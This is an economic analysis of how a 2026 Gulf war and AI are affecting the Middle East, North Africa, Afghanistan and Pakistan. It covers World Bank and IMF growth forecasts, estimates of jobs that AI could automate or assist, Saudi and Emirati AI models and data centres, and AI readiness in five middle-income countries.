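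The two institutions differ most over Kuwait. The World Bank's figures put its output well above the 2025 level, while the IMF's put it 2.5% below. Much of the difference may come from their assumptions about the strait. According to EconoTimes, the IMF assumes that Hormuz will start to reopen in March 2027 and that conditions will be close to normal by October. The Bank's forecast depends on the conflict ending in 2026. Kuwait relies on the strait for its oil exports, so a delay of a few months would weaken its recovery considerably. Little had changed by early November, so the IMF's timetable seems more realistic.

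The two sets of forecasts have Qatar's output at almost the same level in 2027. This may be because repairs to gas plants will limit its recovery no matter when the strait reopens, but it could also be a coincidence, since the IMF expects a much smaller fall in 2026.

The Bank cautions that the rebound mostly restores lost capacity. It expects damaged infrastructure, postponed investment and uncertainty to hold back activity even after oil and gas production recovers. Some losses are more permanent than others. Kuwait can sell the oil it left in the ground this year next year, but hotels in Dubai cannot recover the income from rooms that stood empty in April. Tourism and logistics could also take longer to recover because customers and investors have to believe that the region is safe again.

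### More routes and more sources of growth

Roberta Gatti, the Bank's chief economist for the region, argues that having more energy export routes makes Gulf economies more resilient to trade disruptions. Asharq Al-Awsat's account of its interview with her adds that finding other sources of growth is as important as diversifying export routes and logistics.

The 2026 forecasts support the argument about routes more clearly than the one about sources of growth. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Oman could all export oil without going through Hormuz, and all three have done much better than their neighbours. Bahrain has a more diversified economy, but the IMF still forecasts a severe contraction there. Tourism, aviation and business services also depend on safe travel and trade, so a war in the Gulf can damage them at the same time as oil. Services sold remotely might hold up better,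 and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are investing in one such field, AI. Diversification would also help with problems that a pipeline cannot solve, such as a long fall in the price of oil.

Oil from Saudi Arabia's Red Sea ports can reach Asia directly only by passing Yemen, where Houthi attacks on shipping in 2023 and 2024 drove many vessels away. A second pipeline to the same coast would add capacity but face the same risk. Abdallah Al-Dardari, who directs the United Nations Development Programme's work in the Arab region, wants several trade and energy routes across the region, whether or not Hormuz reopens. Salman (2026), in *Region need new trade routes, with or without Hormuz*, reports that projects and funding for Al-Dardari's proposed Regional Convergence Initiative were still under discussion in October, so it is unlikely to affect exports in 2027.

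## How many jobs AI could automate or assist

The World Bank estimates that, in the short term, AI could automate most of the work in less than 10% of the region's jobs and raise productivity in another 13% to 20%, according to La Presse de Tunisie's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). AI would barely affect the remaining jobs, which make up at least 70% of the total.

These figures are fairly imprecise. "Less than 10%" could mean 4% or 9%. The range of 13% to 20% could describe differences between countries or uncertainty about a single regional average. If it describes countries, the share of workers AI could assist is about 50% higher in the highest country than in the lowest.

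### The region compared with the rest of the world

The Bank published global estimates in its *World Development Report 2026*, nine weeks before the regional report. The Bank's press release for that study, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. The gap is much smaller for the share of jobs in which AI could raise productivity.

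| Economies | Jobs AI could automate | Jobs AI could assist | Remaining jobs | Jobs assisted for each job automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low- and middle-income | 4.5% | 16.2% | 79.3% | 3.6 |
| High-income | 14.2% | 18.7% | 67.1% | 1.3 |
| MENAAP | Less than 10% | 13–20% | More than 70% | More than 1.3 |

MENAAP should fall between the other two rows, because it includes six rich Gulf states and many poorer countries that together have far more workers. As a rough check, if the GCC has one in six of the region's jobs and matches the high-income averages, while every other country matches the averages for developing economies, AI could automate about 6% of the region's jobs and assist about 17%. Both results fit the Bank's regional figures.

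The real share of automatable jobs may be a little lower than 6%. The Gulf employs millions of migrants in construction, transport and domestic work, so its mix of jobs is more manual than that of most rich economies.

### From task scores to a share of jobs

The World Development Report takes its definitions of exposure from a 2026 paper by Gmyrek, Viollaz and colleagues. Gmyrek is a researcher at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. The figures cover 137 countries and measure exposure to generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. The regional report probably uses the same scores or similar ones, because its results closely match the global figures.

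Researchers usually take four steps to estimate how many jobs AI could automate or assist. They start with a list of the tasks in each occupation and score each task on how well AI could do it. They then combine the scores into one result for the occupation. Next, they sort occupations into those AI could mostly automate, those it could assist and those it would leave much as they are. Finally, they count the people in each occupation, normally from labour force surveys, in which interviewers ask a sample of households what work each member does.

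The example below uses invented numbers. A score of 0 means AI cannot do a task, and 1 means it can do the whole task. Occupations with an average score of 0.6 or more count as automatable, and those from 0.3 to below 0.6 count as jobs AI could assist.

| Occupation (invented figures) | Task scores | Average | Category | Workers per 100, country A | Workers per 100, country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
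| Accounts clerk | Entering invoices 0.9, checking totals 0.8, writing standard letters 0.8, phoning suppliers 0.5 | 0.75 | Automation | 6 | 15 |
| Schoolteacher | Preparing lessons 0.7, marking tests 0.6, teaching a class 0.2, meeting parents 0.1 | 0.4 | Augmentation | 16 | 20 |
| Farm worker | Planting 0, harvesting 0, repairing a pump 0.1, planning what to sow 0.3 | 0.1 | Little effect | 78 | 65 |

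AI could automate 6% of jobs in country A and 15% in country B. Every task has the same score in both countries, so the whole difference comes from the jobs people do.

Two occupations could both average 0.5, one because AI does every task moderately well and the other because it does half of them perfectly and the rest not at all. Only the second clearly still needs a person. Some studies, including earlier ILO indexes, have therefore considered both the average score and how widely scores vary within an occupation.

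The World Development Report divides jobs into high, medium, and low or no exposure to AI. It treats high exposure as more likely to lead to automation and medium exposure as more likely to lead to augmentation. These are tendencies, so some workers in high-exposure jobs may keep them with AI's help, and some in medium-exposure jobs may lose them.

The Bank also notes that researchers build most measures of AI exposure in similar ways and that the results are highly correlated. Agreement between two indexes is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods would be. If researchers generally underrate what AI can do in an occupation, most of the indexes will share the error.

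The employment data may be a larger problem in this region than the scores. War makes household surveys difficult to run, so figures for Syria or Yemen may be badly out of date. Elsewhere, surveys from before February 2026 would still count jobs in tourism and aviation that the current war has since destroyed. An index with one score per occupation would also give the same score to a clerk who keeps paper ledgers in Kabul and one who works at a computer in Dubai, although AI can take over the second clerk's work much more easily.

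### Why manual work lowers both figures

Generative AI is best suited to jobs made up mostly of cognitive tasks, such as writing, calculating and analysing. Information technology, finance and business services have many such jobs, but the World Bank notes that these industries employ relatively few people in developing countries. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than 10 people, and more than half of all workers are self-employed. Most of these businesses are in farming, shops and hospitality.

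Manual work lowers the automation figure much more than the augmentation figure. The share of jobs that AI could automate in developing countries is about a third of the share in rich ones, while the share it could assist is nearly nine-tenths of the rich-country share. This is probably because AI can automate a job only if it can do nearly all the tasks, which rules out most work outside an office, but it can assist a worker by doing just some of them. Poor countries have few financial analysts but many shopkeepers, teachers and nurses. A shopkeeper in Karachi, for example, lifts boxes and serves customers, but AI could help with ordering stock, keeping accounts and answering messages.

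A low automation figure is therefore only partly good news. Fewer people are at risk of losing a job to AI soon, but partly because the economy has created so few office jobs, which many of the region's young graduates want. The World Bank says that across developing countries, job losses from AI have been narrow so far but matter disproportionately because knowledge-intensive services provide a growing share of middle-class jobs.

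### Differences by country, skill and sex

The Bank expects the gains to be uneven across income and skill levels, both worldwide and within the region. La Presse de Tunisie gives no figures by country, but if the region follows the global pattern, the high-income GCC states should have the largest share of automatable jobs. Lower-middle-income countries such as Egypt, Morocco and Pakistan should have a smaller share, and low-income countries such as Afghanistan and Yemen the smallest.

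AI's potential to automate or assist work varies more between occupations than between countries. AI can often speed up or take over the work of a bank employee in Cairo or Riyadh, but it may affect a farm worker in the Nile Delta less. A large share of the gains and losses in poorer countries could therefore fall on a fairly small group of educated workers in cities.

The World Bank finds that public administration has more tasks that generative AI could automate or assist than other sectors do, particularly in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Governments are major employers in much of the region and seldom dismiss permanent staff. They could introduce AI without laying anyone off and recruit fewer people instead, so graduates would wait longer for government jobs.

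The figures could also differ considerably between women and men. The ILO's global estimates have placed a larger share of women's jobs than men's in the highest exposure group, because women do more clerical work. The pattern in MENAAP is harder to predict. Many employed women work in schools, clinics and government offices, where AI could assist with or automate many tasks, but in Morocco and Pakistan many others work on farms and would see little direct effect. A regional average for women would combine these groups and leave out the four women in five who are outside the labour force.

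### What exposure leaves out

Exposure describes the tasks in a job. Whether the job survives depends on how employers and customers respond to AI. The World Development Report describes several effects, some of which could preserve jobs and others eliminate them.

When AI takes over tasks, employers need fewer people for the same output. Economists call this the displacement effect. But AI also lowers costs, and if a firm cuts prices as a result, customers may buy more and the firm may need more workers (the productivity effect). New tasks, such as checking AI output, also add some demand for labour (the reinstatement effect).

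Suppose an accounting firm employs ten clerks and AI halves the time each invoice takes. The firm needs five clerks if the number of invoices stays the same, ten if lower prices double it, and more than ten if it grows further, but the clerks' exposure score is the same in all three cases.

AI can also open an occupation to less experienced people by handling the most difficult parts of the work, which could increase employment. That might help young people in the region, many of whom struggle to find a first job, but more competition could hold down the pay of those already in the occupation.

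Evidence from hiring is still limited, but it suggests some displacement. The World Bank reports that the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 reduced demand for the jobs that AI can automate most easily, and that the effect was much smaller in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones. In China, generative AI reduced job postings, especially for highly educated workers at entry level. In India, postings fell for white-collar occupations in which AI could do the most tasks and had the least scope to complement workers, and they again fell most for entry-level workers.

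These results come from job postings, which measure planned hiring and can fall without anyone losing a job. But new hiring matters more in MENAAP than in an ageing country, because the region's working-age population is growing by nearly nine million a year. A slowdown in entry-level hiring would hurt the region's young people even if every current employee stayed in work.

More encouragingly, employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI, according to the World Development Report. This is evidence against the idea that exposure quickly leads to mass layoffs, but it doesn't show that AI caused the growth, since sectors such as information technology were often expanding anyway. Job postings for AI skills have also surged since 2023, mainly for software developers, systems analysts and web developers. Their share of all online postings in the first half of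 2025 was more than five times higher in high-income countries than in middle-income ones, so most of this new demand is probably outside the region.

People who work for foreign clients face a risk that their own country's exposure figure may not capture well. A call-centre worker in Morocco can lose their job if a company in France automates its customer service, even if no Moroccan firm uses AI. One large online freelance platform reported that the number of jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, and the drop was especially sharp in occupations that AI can easily replace. But the World Bank calls the evidence on outsourcing mixed. Some studies suggest that AI could increase outsourcing by making workers more productive, and others find no measurable effect.

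The 13% to 20% figure needs similar care, because an exposure index gives people in the same occupation the same score, even though they may benefit very differently. In Kenya, an AI assistant gave small business owners advice over WhatsApp on matters such as stock and marketing. It helped only those whose businesses were already doing well, who were better at choosing and applying the advice.

Firms in the Bank's research expect large productivity gains from AI and a positive effect on employment. They may be right about their own prospects but wrong about the economy as a whole, since a firm can use AI to expand by taking customers from competitors that then have to cut jobs. Exposure estimates cannot show whether AI will raise or lower total employment.

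### Whether the scores are already out of date

Researchers score each task by what AI can do at the time. A paper published in 2026 probably uses scores from 2025 or earlier, and AI agents, which carry out long pieces of work with little supervision, have improved a great deal since then.

The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how quickly AI agents are improving. It measures how often they complete real freelance projects, which clients had paid people to do, at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

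Progress of this kind could change an exposure estimate suddenly, because the categories have fixed boundaries. Suppose that better AI raises the teacher's four scores in the invented example to 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Their average rises from 0.4 to 0.6, which is the threshold for automation. The automatable share in country A then jumps from 6% to 22%, and the share that AI could assist falls from 16% to zero. Schools would still need teachers, so the example also shows how much the estimates depend on where researchers set the thresholds.

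Better agents would raise the farm worker's score much less. If AI became very good at planning what to sow, and that task's score rose from 0.3 to 0.8, the worker's average would still be only about 0.23. Most work in the region also bears little resemblance to online freelance projects. Recent progress is therefore strong evidence that the estimates understate exposure among programmers, designers and office staff, but only weak evidence that they do so for farming, building or cooking. The World Bank expects AI's future effects to depend partly on whether its abilities spread to manual tasks, which would require capable and affordable robots.

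An updated index might therefore put the share of the region's jobs that AI could automate above 10%, with most of the increase in the Gulf and in the larger cities elsewhere. It is hard to say how far above 10% without scoring the tasks again.

### How quickly people are taking up AI

The main argument against expecting rapid disruption is that most people in poorer countries were not yet using AI much when the Bank collected its data. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries.

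These figures are approximate. The researchers counted internet addresses, so a person with a phone and a laptop could appear twice, which probably inflates the figures most for rich countries. They also undercounted use in China, which lowers the upper-middle-income average. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the roughly fivefold gap between high-income and lower-middle-income countries. The figures include only people who are online, so the gap would be wider as a share of the whole population.

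Technology professionals tend to start using generative AI first and other occupations follow, according to NL4WorldBank's *From predictions to practice* (2026), an article on a Dutch website about the Bank's work. The spread to other occupations is well under way in high-income countries, has begun in middle-income ones and has barely started in low-income ones. If this pattern holds, software developers in Amman or Lahore would feel the effects well before accountants or teachers.

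Firms' use of AI is closer to the level in rich countries, at least for simple tools. The World Bank surveyed formal firms with five or more workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and compared them with firms in the United States.

| Firms using AI in 2026 | Six developing countries, average | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, all surveyed firms | 20% | 34% |
| Chatbots, firms with 5–19 workers | 17% | 24% |
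| Agents or process automation, all surveyed firms | 10% | 24% |
| Agents or process automation, firms with 5–19 workers | 8% | 14% |

The gap is wider for agents and process automation, the tools most likely to take over whole jobs. Chatbots usually leave a worker in charge of the task, so the way developing countries use AI now probably assists workers more than it replaces them. However, Jordan is the only MENAAP country in the survey, and the figures exclude the self-employed and people in the smallest businesses, who together make up most of the workforce in the poorer countries.

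Counting any use of AI, the World Bank gives figures of about 23% of formal firms in India and 43% in the United States.

Adoption has been slow so far but could speed up. More than 70% of small firms in the six developing countries already use messaging apps, social media or a website, and standard business software, and they can often add AI to these at little cost. In Nigeria, 21% of firms that keep most of their records by hand use some form of AI, usually a chatbot on a phone. The ChatGPT figures are also more than a year and a half old.

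Over the next year or two, AI will most likely remain able to do far more office work than it is used for in most of the region. Job losses and productivity gains would then both be smaller than would be possible given the exposure figures. The Gulf states could be an exception, because they have more office jobs, better internet connections and governments that are spending heavily on AI.

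## Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates: building AI models and data centres

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are the only countries in the region that rank in the world's top 25 for both AI model development and high-performance computing, according to La Presse de Tunisie. The World Bank says both countries are investing billions of dollars to become AI hubs.

### What the rankings measure

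La Presse de Tunisie does not name the index behind the finding, so a place in the top 25 is hard to interpret. Rankings of model development often count the notable models that each country's companies and universities release. Few countries release any, so one model can be enough for a high place. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from France. Saudi Arabia, one of the few other countries on the list, had one. *Saudi Arabia ranks third globally in AI model development* (Joudah, 2026) reports a position well inside the top 25, but when so few countries release models, the country in third place can still be far behind the one in second.

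The Top500, the best-known list of supercomputers, is an imperfect measure of a country's computing capacity for AI. It relies on owners to submit their machines, and many companies never submit the clusters they use for AI. It also includes computers that do other work. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has used some of the kingdom's fastest machines to search for oil and gas.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* puts Saudi Arabia among the top ten countries for private investment in AI, according to the Saudi communications ministry's *World Bank 2026 Report Highlights Saudi Arabia's Progress in AI Investment* (2026). In 2025, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had some of the world's highest net inflows of AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members, according to Middle East AI News' *World Bank report refers to UAE’s AI progress*. The Emirates offered AI experts long-term residency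 to attract them.

Saudi Arabia also came fourth of 70 countries for companies' adoption of AI in a ranking by IMD, a Swiss business school, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia achieves leading positions in AI indicators in IMD’s 2026 ranking* (2026). That seems to conflict with a study by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain, which found a wide gap between ambition and adoption in the Middle East and North Africa. MEED's *AI could unlock $1tn for Mena by 2030* (2026) describes Gulf organisations as still piloting AI tools in banking, energy and government. Both findings could be right, because a company testing a chatbot in one department may count as an adopter.

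The figures for AI workers cover 2025, and the investment ranking, published in August 2026, probably does too. They show how attractive the two countries were before the war.

### The companies and their models

Saudi Arabia's main AI company is Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025. It belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and its business ranges from data centres to chatbots. Its main language model, ALLaM, works in Arabic and English. ALLaM began at the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency, whose researchers trained one version from scratch and built others on Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download.

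The Emirati company G42 was founded in 2018. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, and its shareholders include the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala and Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024. G42 helped develop Jais, an Arabic and English language model released in 2023. The developers trained Jais on about twice as much English as Arabic, because there was too little good Arabic text and a model can apply some of what it learns in one language to another.

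The better-known Falcon models come from the Technology Innovation Institute, a separate research centre owned by the Abu Dhabi government. According to Middle East AI News, the World Development Report cites Falcon as one of only a handful of cases of an emerging economy building models from scratch. Ata, in *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption*, also lists Falcon among the World Bank's reasons for ranking the Emirates as a leader in AI. But the Emirates is a high-income country with very large state funds, so Falcon is weak evidence of what Egypt or Pakistan could afford.

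Falcon also shows that a country can develop a model without having the computers at home. The institute trained Falcon 180B, its largest model of 2023, on Amazon's cloud, using about 7 million hours of chip time, which would cost $14 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A cluster of 35,000 chips could do the same work in just over eight days, even if they were no faster than Amazon's. The data centres the two countries are now planning are therefore far larger than they need for models like these. Most of the capacity is for sale, largely to American companies.

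### Data centres and chips

Companies describe the size of a data centre by the electric power it can draw. The largest project in either country is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati and US governments announced in May 2025. At full power, it would use roughly a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE used before the war. G42 is building a 1-gigawatt section called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The table shows what the companies and governments had announced by the end of 2025.

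| | Saudi Arabia | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| Main company | Humain | G42 |
| Long-term plan | About 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6 by 2034 | 5 gigawatts on the Abu Dhabi campus |
| First stage | Sites in Riyadh and Dammam, up to 100 megawatts each, due in early 2026 | 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, due in 2026 |
| Foreign partners | Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, xAI | OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank |
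| Chips the US authorised for the company in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 | Up to 35,000 |

The plans are much bigger than the first stages. Even if Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts opened on time, the campus would end 2026 with 4% of its planned capacity. Humain's first two sites would provide about a tenth of its target for 2030. Humain and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia, which would have more than twice the capacity of those two sites combined.

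Neither country makes advanced AI chips, and companies need a US government licence to export them to the Gulf. The November 2025 authorisations were for the equivalent of Nvidia's GB300, one of its most powerful chips at the time. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the 35,000 allowed to G42 would draw 70 megawatts, about a third of the power of Stargate UAE's first stage and 1.4% of that of the full campus. The Emirates can receive more chips than G42's allowance because American companies can obtain licences for data centres they run in the Gulf themselves, as Microsoft had already done there. But every later stage depends on further US approvals, which a future administration could refuse.

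Industry estimates from 2025 put the cost of a large AI data centre at around $50 billion per gigawatt, most of it for chips and other computing equipment. At that price, the Abu Dhabi campus would cost about $250 billion, or nearly half of the UAE's annual GDP.

### How a data centre affects GDP and jobs

Building a data centre adds less to GDP than the project costs, because GDP covers only what a country produces itself. Statisticians count the whole project as investment and then subtract imports. If a 200-megawatt data centre costs $10 billion, of which $7.5 billion pays for imported chips and machinery, construction adds $2.5 billion to GDP. That is less than 0.5% of the Emirates' GDP of about $550 billion, or a little over 0.2% a year if the work takes two years. The war has had a far larger effect, since the World Bank expects the Emirati economy to shrink by 1.6% in 2026.

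Once the data centre opens, it sells computing, and sales to foreign customers count as exports. A 200-megawatt site could hold about 100,000 chips. If it rents them out for $2.50 an hour and keeps them busy 80% of the time, it earns about $1.75 billion a year, and most of that would count towards GDP. But AI chips age quickly. If the imported equipment lasts five years, the owner has to set aside $1.5 billion a year to replace it. GDP doesn't subtract this cost, so it would greatly overstate the business's value to the country. If a foreign company owns the chips, much of the profit will also leave the country.

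These prices are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. The same site would earn $2.8 billion and be highly profitable at $4 an hour, but at $2 it would earn $1.4 billion, less than the cost of replacing its equipment.

Data centres also employ few people once they are running. When Meta announced a $10 billion data centre in Louisiana in December 2024, it expected up to 5,000 construction workers at the peak and about 500 permanent jobs, or one permanent job for every $20 million invested. The Louisiana site was to have more than 2 gigawatts of capacity, so with the same number of jobs per gigawatt, the full Abu Dhabi campus would employ at most about 1,250 people. In the Gulf, migrants would probably do most of the construction work and send part of their pay to countries such as Pakistan and Egypt.

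The larger gains would have to come from other businesses that use the computing. A Saudi bank or hospital could become more productive with AI, but it could rent the computing from a data centre in Europe. A local data centre helps mainly when the law requires data to stay in the country, an application needs very fast responses, or the state offers computing at a discount.

AI companies might also cluster near the data centres, as governments hope firms will do in special economic zones, where taxes are lower or rules simpler. In its April 2026 study of industrial policy, the World Bank examined 132 such zones in the region and found a link between new zones and nearby economic activity, measured by growth in night-time light. This is only moderately encouraging for data centres, because a zone contains many firms that hire workers and buy from local suppliers, while a data centre is mostly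 a building full of imported machines. Governments may also place zones where they already expect growth, so the zones may not have caused it.

### What the war changed

Before the war, the World Bank was optimistic about the Gulf's digital economy. Its December 2025 *Gulf Economic Update* described an AI-driven surge in digital change and said that structural reforms and "rapid digital innovation" were supporting growth (World Bank, 2025). The Bank expected the Emirates' economy to grow by 4.8% in 2025 and Saudi Arabia's by 3.8%.

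The fighting reached data centres almost at once. At the start of March 2026, Amazon's cloud business reported that drones had struck two of its sites in the Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. Computing services can reach customers abroad without ships, but the strikes showed that the data centres providing them are vulnerable to attack. These are large, expensive targets that cannot be moved, and customers anywhere in the world can lose service when one fails.

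Power supply is another concern, particularly in the Emirates. Before the war the country bought about 2 billion cubic feet of gas a day from Qatar through an undersea pipeline, and gas generates most of its electricity. If the collapse in Qatar's production reduces those deliveries, the Emirates will have to choose between supplying new data centres and supplying other users. Its Barakah nuclear plant, which provides about a quarter of the country's electricity, offers some protection. Saudi Arabia doesn't import gas, but some of its gas is extracted with oil, so cutting oil production also reduces the gas supply. It can burn unsold oil in power stations instead, though this causes more pollution.

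Building data centres has probably become slower and more expensive. Chips are light enough to fly in, but transformers, generators and cooling equipment usually travel by sea. Saudi Arabia can unload them on its Red Sea coast, and the Emirates can unload them at Fujairah, outside the Strait of Hormuz, and move them by road. Ordinary property insurance generally excludes war damage, so owners have to buy separate cover, which becomes expensive or unavailable when attacks are likely.

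Saudi Arabia may find it harder than the Emirates to keep paying for its plans. Humain depends on a sovereign fund with many other large projects to finance, in a year when the World Bank expects the Saudi economy to contract by 2%. Abu Dhabi has far more foreign wealth per citizen. Both countries' plans may depend most on the decisions of foreign customers. OpenAI or xAI can put its next data centre in Texas or Norway, and a company that rents computing for critical services has good reason to want a second site outside the Gulf.

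The capacities were announced before the war, so they are best read as upper limits on what the two countries will have built by the target dates. Long delays look more likely than cancellation, because both governments have made AI central to their plans for an economy after oil, and the war has given them more reason to want income that does not depend on shipping oil by sea.

### Building at the frontier or adapting existing models

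The economic case for building large data centres and models is that the two countries have capital, land, plentiful energy and governments that can approve projects quickly. They can use their energy to sell computing to foreign companies. Doing so may also attract skilled people and give the two governments some influence over a technology that the United States and China dominate.

Renting out computing power is a less secure source of income than selling oil. An oilfield can produce for decades, but a data centre needs new chips every few years, and those chips come from a few foreign suppliers under US licence. Saudi Arabia is also one of the world's cheapest oil producers, but it would have less of a cost advantage in computing, because the chips cost much more than the electricity. If other countries build too many data centres, rental prices will fall for everyone.

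Language is a stronger reason to develop models in the region. Arabic has more than 500 million speakers but makes up less than 1% of the training data of leading models, according to La Presse de Tunisie's *L'arabe pèse moins de 1 % des données d'entraînement de l'IA* (2026). Those speakers are about 6% of the world's population. Even the most advanced models are less accurate in Arabic dialects than in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and official documents. This is a practical problem because people often use dialect when they talk to a shop or a government office.

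Developers lack text and recorded speech in Moroccan, Egyptian, Gulf and other Arabic dialects, and more computing would not fill that gap. With such data, they could adapt an existing model. Even the region's leading producers adapt models when that is cheaper. In 2025 the Technology Innovation Institute built Falcon Arabic, which covers standard Arabic and some dialects, by training an existing Falcon model on about 600 billion more tokens (words or parts of words). The original model had needed about 14 trillion, so the adaptation took roughly 4% as much training. K2 Think, another Emirati model from that year, was built on Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download.

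The World Bank favours adaptation for most developing economies. The World Development Report sets out three stages, "adopt, adapt, and advance". Countries start by using existing tools, then fit them to local languages, data and institutions, and build the skills and infrastructure to do more. The World Bank also warns them against wasting scarce resources or relying too heavily on one supplier.

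That advice leaves room for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates to build at the frontier, since both are rich and already have some of the necessary foundations. But calling them aspiring producers does not mean the Bank expects their spending to pay off. The Bank also praises much cheaper work. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the World Development Report presents SDAIA's data-sharing system as a model for other countries. The system connects more than 60 Saudi government bodies, each of which keeps its data on its own computers. A poorer government could copy the approach without building a large data centre.

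The Bank also worries more generally about state-led business. Much of the region's industrial policy runs through sovereign wealth funds and state-owned companies, as Humain and G42 illustrate. State-owned companies account for about 20% to 50% of the value the region's economies produce, and the October report finds that they stifle competition, according to La Presse de Tunisie. A state-backed AI company can raise money that a start-up could not. If it also gets the best government contracts and the cheapest computing, smaller firms may be unable to compete.

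The Gulf's investment in AI could be more useful to the rest of the region if countries shared resources. The World Bank considers regional cooperation one of the largest and least used opportunities in AI, and suggests shared computing, common language datasets and coordinated rules. With shared computing, a university in Tunis could train a dialect model on a Saudi cluster without its government having to buy its own. At present, many AI specialists leave the region's middle-income countries for the Gulf and for richer economies elsewhere, so part of the Saudi and Emirati gain in talent is a loss for countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Tunisia.

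## Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Pakistan and Tunisia: technical talent with gaps in readiness

Just over half of the region's people live in Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Pakistan and Tunisia. According to La Presse de Tunisie, the World Bank groups these five countries because they have technical talent and growing digital industries but large gaps in AI readiness. None can buy as much computing power as the Gulf states. Their main asset is people who can write software and adapt AI tools for local use, and many of them could earn several times as much abroad.

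### Readiness in each country

The IMF's AI Preparedness Index scores countries from 0 to 1 on digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. Pakistan's score in the table comes from the IMF's 2023 data. The other four are recent scores from the Economic Research Forum, a Cairo-based network of economists. The obstacles in the last column are examples from outside the index.

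| Economy | IMF score | A practical obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.48 | About one in five Jordanians in the labour force has no job |
| Tunisia | 0.47 | Currency controls limit spending on foreign online services |
| Morocco | 0.43 | Businesses have yet to adopt advanced digital technology widely |
| Egypt | 0.39 | Power stations depend on gas, which ran short in 2023 and 2024 |
| Pakistan | About 0.37 | More than two people in five did not use the internet in 2024–25 |

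Saudi Arabia scores 0.58, so Jordan's score is about as close to Saudi Arabia's as to Pakistan's. The five countries have similar strengths but different needs. Pakistan still has to get much of its population online, while Jordan's more pressing problem is a shortage of employers who need the skills its graduates already have.

Removing some obstacles costs far less than building a data centre. For years, Tunisian rules let an individual spend only about 1,000 dinars (some $330) a year on foreign digital services. An AI subscription at $20 a month would use up more than two-thirds of that. However, a government short of foreign currency has reasons to keep such a limit.

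Weak demand from businesses is harder to fix. A company that rarely changes its products has little use for an AI engineer, however good the local universities are. Across MENAAP, only 16% of firms introduced a new product or service in the past three years, compared with 29% in other emerging and developing economies, according to La Presse de Tunisie. Fewer than one in five firms formally trains its workers, compared with 30% elsewhere. In the region's middle-income economies, 49% of firms call corruption and political instability major constraints.

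Morocco has the same problem despite its rapid growth. In July, the World Bank's *Public investment powers Morocco's strongest growth in a decade* (2026) attributed that growth to infrastructure spending and a recovery in farming, and said the next large gain in productivity would depend on how widely businesses adopt advanced digital technology.

### Growth of 4.3% in a year of war

The World Bank expects the developing oil importers to grow by 4.3% in 2026, while the region as a whole contracts. Press accounts disagree about whether this is faster than in 2025. The Jerusalem Post puts growth in 2025 at 3.9%. EconoTimes says the Bank raised its forecast from 3.9%, which would make that figure an earlier prediction for 2026.

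National figures make The Jerusalem Post's version plausible. Egypt grew by about 4.4% and Pakistan by about 3% in the fiscal year ending in June 2025, and the two countries produce roughly three-quarters of the group's output. Egypt's growth picked up in the second half of 2025, so an average of about 3.9% for that year is reasonable. The Bank could also have earlier forecast 3.9% for 2026, in which case both accounts would be correct. The importers' growth has sped up during the war if 3.9% was the 2025 rate, but has merely been better than the Bank expected if it was only a forecast.

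The Bank has also raised its 2026 growth forecast for Morocco by 0.2 percentage points since April, to 4.4%, according to Hespress' *البنك الدولي يتوقع تباطؤ نمو المغرب رغم تحسن الآفاق الاقتصادية* (2026). The article's headline describes this growth as a slowdown, so Morocco cannot explain any acceleration in the group. *Banque mondiale* (Ben Hayoun, 2026) attributes the forecast to investment, tourism and strong exports.

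None of these explanations involves local businesses becoming more productive with AI. AI may have helped indirectly by strengthening the world economy, which increases demand for Moroccan cars and brings more tourists to Egypt. Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank in Talks with Dozens of Countries about Crisis Aid* (2026) reports that the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, credits large AI investments with part of the global economy's resilience.

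### Fuel, remittances and debt

The importers face higher inflation, tighter budgets, higher borrowing costs and possibly less money from workers in the Gulf. The importance of each varies greatly among the five countries. Most Moroccans and Tunisians who work abroad live in Europe, so their families depend less on Gulf employers than families in Egypt, Jordan and Pakistan do.

Pakistan spent about $16 billion on imported oil and gas in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. The World Bank's June projection for oil in 2026 was about 30% above the pre-war price. If the price of all Pakistan's imported fuel rose by that much, the same quantity would cost nearly $5 billion more, or about 1.2% of GDP. The actual increase may be smaller, because oil returned to its pre-war price for a time in June.

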